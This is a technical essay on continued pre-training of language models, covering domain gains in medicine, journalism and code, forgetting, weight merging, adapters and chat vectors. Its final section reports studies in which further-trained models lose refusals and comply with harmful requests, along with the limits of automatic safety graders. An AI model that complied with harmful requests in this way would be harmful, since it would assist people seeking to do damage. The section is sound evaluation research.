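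In the same writing test, the model beat its parent in 12 of 13 categories. It also matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-Coder-30B in eight, but those two are tuned for conversation and the test asked for plain continuation. Some of the improvement in perplexity may come from memorisation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge needing a more thorough check for duplicates between training and test code.

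*MedLLM* (2026) describes a small model (0.1 billion parameters) that got better at predicting medical text without any measurable gain in medical knowledge. Its perplexity roughly halved over 1.26 billion tokens of medical training text, but its average accuracy on three benchmarks went from 29.9 to 30.0 percent. On one of them, which has four options per question, it scored 26.7 percent, when guessing would give 25.

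### German medicine

Data-protection rules often oblige hospitals to run models on their own hardware, which favours small models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether further training could bring a 7-billion-parameter model close to the performance of a 24-billion-parameter one. They used a classifier to pick 7.3 million medical documents out of 428 million German web documents and trained three instruction-tuned models on them for two passes. They then merged each further-trained model with its parent to restore its ability to follow instructions. They named the merged models DeFineMed. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of German medical questions.

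| Parent and training text | Training tokens | Parent | After continued pre-training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medical | 25.1 billion | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 22.1 billion | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B, medical | 19.2 billion | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unfiltered German | 22.1 billion | 59.1 | 61.7 | 62.9 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter models gained several times the standard error from training on medical text. The 24-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points before merging, which could be chance.

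The run on unfiltered German text tested whether the medical content mattered. Less than 1 percent of those documents were medical, yet Qwen2.5 gained 2.6 points from them, compared with 5.8 points from medical text. Nearly half of the improvement from medical text may therefore have come from additional training on German rather than from the medical content.

The team also had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of written answers. The merged Qwen model won 66 percent of comparisons with its parent. It won 31 percent against the unadapted Mistral Small 24B, while its parent won 9 percent. The adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its parent, despite scoring higher on the medical questions. Further training also introduced a fault in Mistral 7B, which mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers after merging, compared with 12 before.

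A later study suggests that written answers and multiple-choice scores can disagree because they improve at different rates. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight instruction-tuned Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to German medicine and tested 18 checkpoints of each. The quality of written answers, as judged by GPT-5-mini, reached 90 percent of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. Only six models allowed a direct comparison, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

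In separate ratings of the answers, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept improving until the end of training. On HealthBench, where doctors write the marking criteria, only two of the eight models ended up scoring higher than their parent models. A developer who stops training once the judged quality levels off may get a model that sounds more expert than it is.

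### Swedish journalism

Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Reading the News*, found that training on news alone made a model worse at newsroom tasks. Their corpus contained 8.5 billion tokens from 14.6 million articles that Bonnier News publications ran between 1991 and 2026. Their benchmark had six tasks, including headline writing, topic classification and a general-knowledge quiz. They trained the base model Ministral 3 3B on news alone and on seven mixes of news and replay text, in separate runs of 8,000 steps. Each type of replay text in a mix made up 10 percent of the mix's tokens.

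| Training text | Average score on newsroom tasks |
|---|---|
| None (the parent) | 39.73 |
| News only | 36.98 |
| News, English, general Swedish | 39.02 |
| News and one type of replay, or news, code and English | 39.99 to 40.06 |
| News, code, general Swedish | 41.34 |
| News, code, English, general Swedish | 41.48 |

Only mixes with replay beat the parent model, and one mix with replay still scored below it. Four others beat it by only about 0.3 points. The two clear improvements came from mixes that included both code and general Swedish.

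The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter version on the best mix. The average score rose from 41.6 to 44.1 when they trained all the weights, and to 44.5 when they trained only low-rank adapters. Knowledge improved most. With adapters, the quiz score rose from 60.1 to 71.4, and the score on a separate test of facts about Sweden rose from 20.6 to 42.2. Topic classification fell from 72.8 to 68.9, perhaps because sorting articles by subject takes little specialist knowledge.

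These gains did not show up on a general Swedish benchmark. The average score on the Swedish part of EuroEval fell from 58.7 to 57.4 with adapters and to 45.9 with full training. Borggren and colleagues attribute the decline partly to forgetting and partly to the benchmark, since some of its tasks are machine translations. The largest drops were on two translated tests.

### Medical models that did not beat their parents

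By 2024, developers had released many medical versions of general models, often claiming better performance. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven such language models with the general models they were built from, using 13 sets of medical questions. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter a model's score, so the team searched for the best prompt for each model. For prompts with three worked examples, they tried 110 combinations of format and examples on validation questions. They counted one model as better than the other only if the difference on the test questions was statistically significant.

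With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1 percent of the comparisons, tied 49.8 percent and lost 38.2 percent. Only BioMistral 7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its parent was weak. Two image-and-text models did no better.

In tests without examples in the prompt, the medical language models won 9.4 percent of comparisons under the strict method. They won 70.5 percent when the team chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to its parent and ignored statistical uncertainty. Much of the reported progress in medical models could therefore have come from how developers tested them.

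*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ten medical language models and added questions about patients' clinical notes. With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 26.7 percent of the comparisons on clinical notes and lost 56.7 percent. After parents and descendants went through the same kind of fine-tuning for each task, the medical models were ahead by an average of 1.6 percent on medical knowledge and showed no significant overall advantage on clinical notes.

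These results apply more to some kinds of further training than to others. Some of the ten models had trained largely on conversations and exam questions, which is closer to fine-tuning. Meditron, trained on medical papers and clinical guidelines, is a more direct test of continued pre-training. When given three examples, its 7-billion-parameter version performed worse than its parent on 77 percent of the knowledge tests and better on none. Most of the medical models relied on papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and their parents may already have learned from many of the same papers.

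Later results are more favourable. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found that six recent medical models mostly outperformed their general counterparts. The medical models' training included medical post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continued pre-training. The DeFineMed results are better evidence of that effect, though they come from German tests and models with room to improve. The 2024 findings are still a reason not to assume that more medical text will help a strong general model, particularly if the text is already public and in English.

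### What a fair comparison requires

Parent and descendant should receive the same post-training before the test. If $P$ is the parent, $C$ the continued pre-training, $R$ a fixed post-training recipe and $S$ the test score, the gain from continued pre-training is

$$G = S\big(R(C(P))\big) - S\big(R(P)\big)$$

Cursor's headline comparison does not isolate the gain from continued pre-training, because Kimi K2.5 did not go through Cursor's reinforcement learning. The Swedish study shows how much post-training can matter. Borggren and colleagues took the difference in weights between Ministral's instruction-tuned and base versions and added it to their adapter-trained 8-billion-parameter model. The result scored 46.0, 4.4 points above Ministral's base version but only 2.6 above its instruction-tuned version. The 2.6-point gain is the fairer estimate of what the newspaper text contributed.

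Testers should also search equally thoroughly for a good prompt for each model. Giving both models the same prompt can be unfair if the tester chose the wording to suit one of them. Testers should choose prompts using questions outside the final test, as Jeong and colleagues did.

The test must contain enough questions to distinguish a gain from chance. Suppose that, out of $n$ questions, the descendant alone answers a share $b$ correctly and the parent alone a share $c$. The gain in accuracy is $b-c$, with a standard error of

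$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 500 questions, $b = 12$ percent and $c = 9$ percent, the gain is 3 points and the standard error is about 2. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, which includes zero, so the result is a tie. The German version of MedQA, one of the four tests behind the DeFineMed averages, also has 500 questions.

Test questions leaked into the new corpus favour the descendant, while those leaked into the original training data can raise the parent's score and leave less room for improvement. Borggren and colleagues removed the articles behind five of their six tasks from their training corpus, but could not check Ministral's original training data, which is undisclosed. Jeong and colleagues excluded a model from any test whose training questions it had already seen.

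A comparison with training on general text shows whether the specialised content mattered, as the run on unfiltered German text did for DeFineMed. For questions of fact, the parent model should also be tested with retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt without changing the model. The German and Swedish knowledge tests measured what models could answer from memory, so they don't show whether a parent with access to the same documents would have done as well.

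### When continued pre-training is likely to pay

Further training is best suited to fields where the parent is weak and the developer has text that the parent has probably not seen. In Singh and colleagues' tests on the kinds of code used in training, perplexity fell from 7.79 to 1.48 on wireless software, but only from 2.42 to 1.05 on hardware register definitions, which the parent already predicted well. Mistral 7B gained more from German medical text than the stronger Mistral Small 24B did. A publisher's archive or a company's private code is more likely to contain something new to the parent than a public collection of English medical papers.

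The case for further training is stronger when model size is limited. In their later study, Doll and colleagues found that small models gained more in judged answer quality per unit of computing power, though larger ones came closer to matching the next size up. A hospital that can run only a 7-billion-parameter model may benefit from adapting it. A 24-billion-parameter model is the better choice if the hospital can run one, since the unadapted Mistral Small scored 71.9 on the medical tests and the adapted Qwen model scored 65.3.

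Retrieval suits facts that change often, or answers that need a citation. Adding a document to a search index is much cheaper than another training run, and the user can check the source. In the EntiGraph experiment, supplying the documents with the question raised accuracy more than training on text generated from them. The case for continued pre-training is stronger when the useful knowledge is a pattern spread over many documents, such as a chip maker's coding conventions. A model can also combine the two, as Composer 2 does when it searches a codebase while drawing on what it learned in training.

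A newer general model can overtake a specialised one within about a year. Jeong and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama 3 8B, a general model, already ranked above the older medical model Meditron 70B on a public medical leaderboard. In Warner and colleagues' tests two years later, proprietary general models had the best overall results on both sets of medical benchmarks. A developer who adapts an open-weight model may therefore have to repeat the work on a newer parent to keep the advantage.

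## What it forgets, and how merging weights restores it

Training a model further on a new field can weaken its other abilities. A model trained further on case law may get worse at writing Python, or stop following instructions about format. Replay reduces these losses, but developers who start from an instruction-tuned parent often find it isn't enough. Many then average the new weights with the parent's, which can restore much of what the model lost while keeping part of what it learned.

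### How training on new text damages old abilities

Each training step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the new text. The effect on old abilities depends on whether that direction also suits the old text. If $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the slopes of the two losses, a step with a small learning rate $\eta$ changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \sum_j g_{\text{old},j}\; g_{\text{new},j}$$

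Each weight $j$ contributes one product to the sum. If a model has two weights, with slopes of 2 and 1 on the new text and −1 and 1 on the old, the products are −2 and 1. They add up to −1, so the step raises the old loss. The change to the second weight lowers the loss on both kinds of text, but the change to the first raises the old loss by twice as much as the second lowers it.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that training language models on new data changed 50 to 75 percent of their parameters in ways that harmed old knowledge. This harm outweighed the benefit from changes to the other parameters.

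*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced some of this forgetting to the rows of the output table for tokens that almost never appear in the new training data. At every position, training raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all the others. During training on Korean, for example, many English tokens almost never come next, so their scores keep falling. Adam, the usual training algorithm, makes this worse. It divides each update by the recent size of the slope plus a small constant, so even a tiny but steady push can produce a full-sized step.

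Han and colleagues raised that constant for the output table alone, in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. This removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven of eight settings where training was stable, and it did not slow learning of the new text. Correcting the same rows after training recovered less than 5 percent, presumably because the rest of the model had changed along with them.

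### Why an instruction-tuned parent loses more

Plain text contains few examples of an assistant answering a user. In a document, a question may be followed by another question or an unrelated paragraph. Training an instruction-tuned model on such text therefore pulls it back towards continuing documents, as a base model does.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal compared models before and after post-training, then fine-tuned the post-trained versions to add new knowledge. Tasks that had gained more from post-training tended to lose more in the fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the gain and the drop. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell by about 8 to 15 points. Scores hardly changed on tests where post-training had brought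 little improvement. These were fine-tuning runs, so the drop may be a different size after training on billions of tokens of plain text.

Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues tested continued pre-training directly in *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024). They trained Llama 3 70B Instruct on filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, with about one token of general text for every 70 from the filings. After 20 billion tokens, the model scored lower on all four suites of general tests, but its perplexity on general text also fell, so that measure did not reveal the loss.

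### Counting the answers that go wrong

An average score can also hide forgetting, because new correct answers cancel out lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. It uses "post-training" broadly, to include continued pre-training. It measures forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards. It counts changes in the other direction separately, as backward transfer.

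Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so some of these changes are lucky guesses that later failed. If a model guesses evenly among $k$ options, it makes one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. With accuracy $p$ before training and $q$ after it, the expected share of questions that go from a lucky guess to a wrong answer is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-p}{k-1}\,(1-q)$$

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed share. They also calculate the most a model could forget, which is the share it truly knew at the start:

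$$F_{\text{max}} = \frac{kp-1}{k-1}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 75 afterwards. Its average has fallen by 5 points, but if 12 answers went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, the observed forgetting is 12 percent. The chance correction is (0.20 / 3) × 0.25, or 1.7 percent, which leaves 10.3 percent. Without guessing, the model could have answered about 73 percent of the questions before training, so it forgot roughly a seventh of those answers.

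The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it can't answer a question, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Some noise remains after the correction. One 32-billion-parameter model still showed 1.3 percent forgetting, although the team believes training barely changed it.

The study covered 12 benchmarks and almost 30 pairs of models. Its examples of continued pre-training were Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by training its general Qwen2.5 base models further on code and mathematics. The table gives averages over eight categories of questions, after the correction for chance. The share forgotten is the first column divided by the second.

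| Model | Forgotten (%) | Most it could forget (%) | Share forgotten | Newly correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 6.8 | 50.9 | 13% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 60.4 | 13% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0 | 71.8 | 11% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 | 74.6 | 9% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 60.4 | 21% | 6.3 |

Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. The raw amount forgotten doesn't fall steadily with size, but larger models started with more knowledge and lost a smaller share of it.

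Qwen2.5-Math forgot far more than the coding model of the same size. Its largest loss, 20 percent, was in a category that includes history, law and philosophy. Even in mathematics, it lost 7.5 percent of the answers and gained only 4.3 percent. The team had to limit the model's answers to about 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for most other models, and this may have reduced the number it got right.

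Some apparent forgetting is a failure to use knowledge the model still has. The coding models appeared to forget much more when the team asked them questions in a chat format without examples. They often replied with code that contained the answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt recovered many of the answers. If a different prompt can recover forgotten knowledge, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in describing it as destroyed and impossible to recover without retraining.

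### Averaging the old and new weights

Linear merging takes a weighted average of the parent and the further-trained model, one weight at a time:

$$\text{merged} = (1-a)\times\text{parent} + a\times\text{further-trained}$$

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the parent and 0.80 after further training. With $a = 0.3$, the merged weight is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59. The merge keeps 30 percent of the change, so the weight differs from the parent's by 0.09 instead of 0.30. A merged descendant is therefore closer to its parent than the unmerged version was, which matters when someone compares weights to establish descent.

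A merged model can keep a larger share of the benefit of further training than of the damage, because near a minimum a loss rises with roughly the square of the distance from it. Suppose the parent is at the minimum of the old loss and the further-trained model is at the minimum of the new one. If the merged model keeps a fraction $a$ of the change in weights, it keeps $a^2$ of the damage to the old loss and $1-(1-a)^2$ of the improvement in the new one. With $a = 0.3$, that is 9 percent of the damage and 51 percent of the improvement. Real loss curves are less regular, and the calculation becomes unreliable when the two models are far apart.

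*ORBIT* (2026) credits Wortsman and colleagues with introducing this remedy for fine-tuned models in 2022. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field, describes it as common practice but perhaps less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Doll and colleagues used SLERP, one of several variants, for their German medical models. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, and they varied the mix from layer to layer. The merged models followed instructions again, but their answers became wordier.

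Siriwardhana and colleagues used TIES, a merging method that discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should rise or fall. Merging recovered much of what their model had lost on general tests. Perplexity on the financial filings rose slightly but stayed below the parent's. On one test of questions about tables and text, the model clearly beat its parent only after the merge.

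Merging does not always work. When Harmon and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with its parent, even a small share of the parent made the model worse. The reasoning model OpenThinker3 repeated words and often gave no answer after being merged with its parent, though an earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly. The team suggests that the weights of some pairs may have drifted too far apart to average. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports a similar failure with Goedel-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model descended from Qwen3-32B. No mix of the two kept both the descendant's skill at proofs and the parent's skill at using tools.

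Some of these failures involve heavy training on reasoning or proofs, which may change the weights differently from continued pre-training. The Qwen2.5-Coder result is harder to dismiss, but both models in that merge were base models, so there was no assistant behaviour to restore. In all of these cases, the merged models were also tested without further training, whereas Thomson's developers trained theirs further before testing them.

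### Thomson's merging experiment

Chen and colleagues first tried to prevent forgetting with low-rank adapters, lower learning rates and shorter training runs. Each method preserved more general ability but weakened learning in the target fields to a similar extent. After post-training, none of these models beat one that had no continued pre-training, either in the target fields or in general ability.

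The team then varied three settings:

- The learning rate was 0.000002, 0.000005, 0.00001 or 0.00002.
- The training budget was 20, 40, 100 or 200 billion tokens.
- The merge ratio ran from 1:9, which is one part further-trained model to nine parts earlier model, to 10:0, which means no merge.

Every version received the same amount of post-training before the final tests. Training strength, measured as the learning rate times the number of tokens, differed by a factor of 100 between the gentlest and strongest settings. Strong training followed by a conservative merge, which keeps only a small part of the change, beat the gentler methods on both target and general scores. With strong enough training, the merged model also beat the version without continued pre-training on both scores.

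This result was not obvious, because a gentle run and a scaled-back strong run can both end up close to the starting weights, though not necessarily at the same weights. The difference may be that a short run mostly learns the most common patterns in the new text, while a long run has time to learn rarer facts, some of which survive the merge. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their general score came from CapTrack, the set of tests they used to monitor forgetting during development, so the separate tests of the finished model are a useful check.

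### The finished model against its parent

The team used the version with altered political answers, not Alibaba's original, as the merge partner. It also released that version as Snowdon, whose scores help show when the gains and losses occurred.

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
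| General average | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |

The last six rows show the general average and five of the nine categories that make it up. Thomson's scores reflect the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much merging contributed.

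The legal gain came entirely after the Snowdon stage. Most of the rise in the general average comes from tests on long documents, where Snowdon had already improved. Without that category, the average rises only from 76.0 to 76.9. That still suggests Thomson kept most of its parent's general ability.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge mild forgetting only in coding. Three of the four points had already been lost by the Snowdon stage, so continued pre-training cannot explain most of the loss. The biggest drop was on Terminal-Bench, from 54.0 to 48.3. That is about five of its 89 tasks, which is small enough to be due to chance.

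### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, limit how much training can change a model. For each large, frozen weight matrix, training adjusts two small ones and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the number in $W$. The change to $W$ therefore has at most 16 independent directions.

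*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper, found that models trained with adapters on code and mathematics learned less than fully trained ones but also forgot less. Chen and colleagues' early trials fit the same pattern. The adapter version of the Swedish newspaper model, however, learned slightly more than the fully trained version and forgot much less. Adapters may be enough when a model needs to learn relatively little, but the Swedish experiment used a single 8-billion-parameter model.

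The protection also depends on what else the developer trains. A developer who adds tokens for a new language has to train the output table too. When Han and colleagues let that table change freely alongside the adapters, forgetting rose 23-fold, but their adjustment to Adam prevented this increase.

### Adding back the chat vector

A developer can also avoid training the instruction-tuned model on plain text at all. As in the Swedish newspaper project, the developer trains the base model further and then adds the difference between the original instruction-tuned and base models:

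$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{further-trained base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The difference in brackets is called the chat vector. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.56 in the instruction-tuned one, and further training of the base model moves it to 0.80. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the result is 0.83. Merging with the parent would pull the weight back towards 0.50, whereas adding the chat vector keeps the change from further training and adds half the change from instruction tuning.

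In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to compare this approach with training the instruction-tuned model directly on the new text. Adding the difference afterwards gave an average score 4 points higher with 500 million new tokens and 5 points higher with a billion. These are small amounts of text for continued pre-training, but the advantage grew with the amount, as expected if training on plain text gradually weakens assistant behaviour.

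In the Estonian project, Dorkin and colleagues gave the further-trained Llama its own instruction and preference tuning, then added half of Meta's chat vector, leaving out the embedding layer.

| Llama 3.1 8B version | Estonian average | English average | English instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 51.0 | 68.8 | 81.1 |
| Estonian model without chat vector | 57.6 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
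| Estonian model with chat vector | 63.9 | 66.5 | 81.7 |

The chat vector recovered more than half of the loss in the average English score and all of the loss in instruction following. It did not improve the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which stayed near 36, compared with 52 for Meta's model. Estonian speakers preferred the version with the chat vector in direct comparisons.

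The improvement in Estonian is surprising because Meta's instruction-tuned model is weak in that language. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the chat vector carries ways of reasoning and following instructions that don't depend on the language, though they say the mechanism is unclear.

The method requires both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, and some developers publish only one. Users also have to find the best value of $\alpha$ by trial and error. Better scores do not show that the chat vector restores refusals. Dorkin and colleagues ran no dedicated safety tests in Estonian, and they warn users not to assume that the model inherited Llama's safety behaviour.

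## What happens to refusals and other trained safety behaviour

The way to measure a loss of refusals depends on whether continued pre-training started from an instruction-tuned model or a base model. If the model was instruction-tuned, a tester can compare its refusals before and after the training. A base model rarely refuses to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the further-trained model with the original developer's instruction-tuned version, which a customer could have used instead.

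Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. The clearest cases of continued pre-training are the medical model BioMistral, two versions of Llama 2 adapted to law and finance, and Thomson. None of the studies below tested these models immediately before and after continued pre-training.

### Specialised models and dangerous questions

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers took hazardous substances and concepts from regulations and technical standards, and used a language model to write varied requests involving them. GPT-5 judged whether each answer broke a safety policy.

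BioMistral gave a violating answer to 91.5 percent of the requests and Med-LLaMA3, another medical model, to 75.2 percent. Four other specialised models ranged from 59.3 to 72.9 percent. Among general models, the rate was 20.4 percent for GPT-5, 54.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 84.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

The two medical models had different starting points. BioMistral's developers continued pre-training the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on biomedical papers, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this made it less likely to refuse. They describe Med-LLaMA3 as built from a base model and suggest that it received too little safety training afterwards. Both explanations are inferences, because the study did not test the parent models. The BioMistral version tested had also been merged with its parent, so merging does not guarantee safe behaviour, particularly if the parent rarely refused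 to begin with.

Model size may explain part of the result. A general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters had a violation rate of 94.8 percent, higher than BioMistral's. The team also removed material that drew no harmful answers from three small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so the test is deliberately hard for models of that size.

Continued pre-training does not always remove refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested public versions of Llama 2 7B Chat for law and finance. Cheng and colleagues made both models by continued pre-training on specialised text rewritten as reading exercises, though the paper calls them fine-tuned. Neither model complied with any of 100 direct harmful requests, but on harmful requests from their own fields, the law model complied with 17.0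 percent and the finance model with 8.5 percent. Llama 2 7B Chat's scores on the same requests would show whether the training caused those failures. The text's question-and-answer form may have helped preserve the refusals.

### Medical models against their general counterparts

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) includes a paired comparison. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated hospital room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment, and received 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as ignoring an alarm or displaying a patient's records on a television. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

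The average violation rate across 72 models was 54.4 percent. Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones. Their violation rate averaged 3.4 percentage points lower than that of the general models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), and only seven of the 14 had a lower rate than their counterpart.

That average combines changes in opposite directions. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. A medical label is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse, and the developer's training recipe probably matters more.

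The study may understate how much medical training can reduce refusals, because many of the general models already refused few requests. Most of the medical models descend from Llama, and every Llama model in the study had a violation rate above 60 percent. Nakao and Takemoto call all 14 cases fine-tuning and analyse them together, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of continued pre-training or distinguish base parents from instruction-tuned ones.

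### Refusals lost after harmless fine-tuning

Controlled experiments show more directly that harmless training data can weaken refusals. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing such losses, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. In one case study, they fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations.

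The model's refusal rate fell from 87.0 to 57.5 percent on HarmBench and from 96.0 to 81.5 percent on AdvBench, both standard sets of harmful requests. Accuracy on medical exam questions hardly changed, going from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, so a developer who checked only medical accuracy would have missed the drop in refusals.

The team also used low-rank adapters to fine-tune four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with one pass over each. The table gives each model's average refusal rate across seven tests and the change in percentage points.

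| Model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the subject of the data did not reliably predict by how much. Training on code almost eliminated refusals in one model and left another unchanged. Refusal rates also varied by test. After medical training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 percent of HarmBench requests but only 22.1 percent of AdvBench requests. The figures come from single runs with one training recipe, so small differences between them mean little.

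General safety tests can also miss failures specific to the new field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending decisions, the share of answers citing characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

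### Thomson's safety scores

Chen and colleagues report scores for the model Thomson on robustness and adversarial testing, where higher is better. The middle column shows the scores for Snowdon, the version before continued pre-training.

| Test | Qwen parent | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, large model | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing, large model | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
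| Robustness, small model | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |
| Adversarial testing, small model | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

The large Thomson scored lower than its parent on both tests, but continued pre-training is unlikely to be the cause. Both scores had dropped much further by the Snowdon stage, and the later stages recovered most of the loss. Merging can't explain the recovery, because the team merged with Snowdon rather than the original Qwen model. Post-training is the most likely explanation, since legal and tax documents contain few refusals.

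The small Thomson was more robust than its parent and did about as well in adversarial testing. The large model's average score for safety and values rose from 71.4 to 83.6, but only because the average includes political neutrality, which improved sharply.

### How far to trust automatic graders

Most of these studies rely on automatic graders, models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested whether one such grader, Qwen3Guard, stays reliable when the model it grades has been fine-tuned. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained with three random seeds and gave each resulting model 291 harmful requests in each test language.

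The share of Korean answers that the grader flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent, with no clear change in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem. The Korean rate still rose to about 18 percent when the team removed all Korean examples from the training data.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the runs without knowing which model had written them. They found that unsafe answers rose by 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points after fine-tuning, compared with 14.1 for the grader. The loss of safety was therefore real, but the readers' estimates were about 40 to 75 percent of the grader's figure. One author had earlier read three other samples and found no significant rise, despite knowing what the team expected.

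A grader that always makes the same kinds of error would not exaggerate a rise in this way. Suppose it flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful answers goes from $h_0$ to $h_1$, and the grader's false-alarm rate rises by $\delta$ after fine-tuning, the measured change is

$$\Delta = (s-f)(h_1-h_0) + \delta\,(1-h_1)$$

With $s = 90$ percent and $f = 2$ percent, a true rise from 5 to 11 percent would be measured as a rise of 5.3 points if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. If the false-alarm rate also rose, from 2 to 7 percent, the measured rise would be 9.7 points.

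The readers' labels suggest that the grader's false-alarm rate rose after fine-tuning. Among answers that one reader considered safe, the grader flagged 6 of 138 from the original model and 17 of 111 from the fine-tuned one. The sample over-represented requests on which the grader's verdict had changed, so these shares are not typical. The grader also flagged a larger share of the fine-tuned model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, by 5.5 percentage points.

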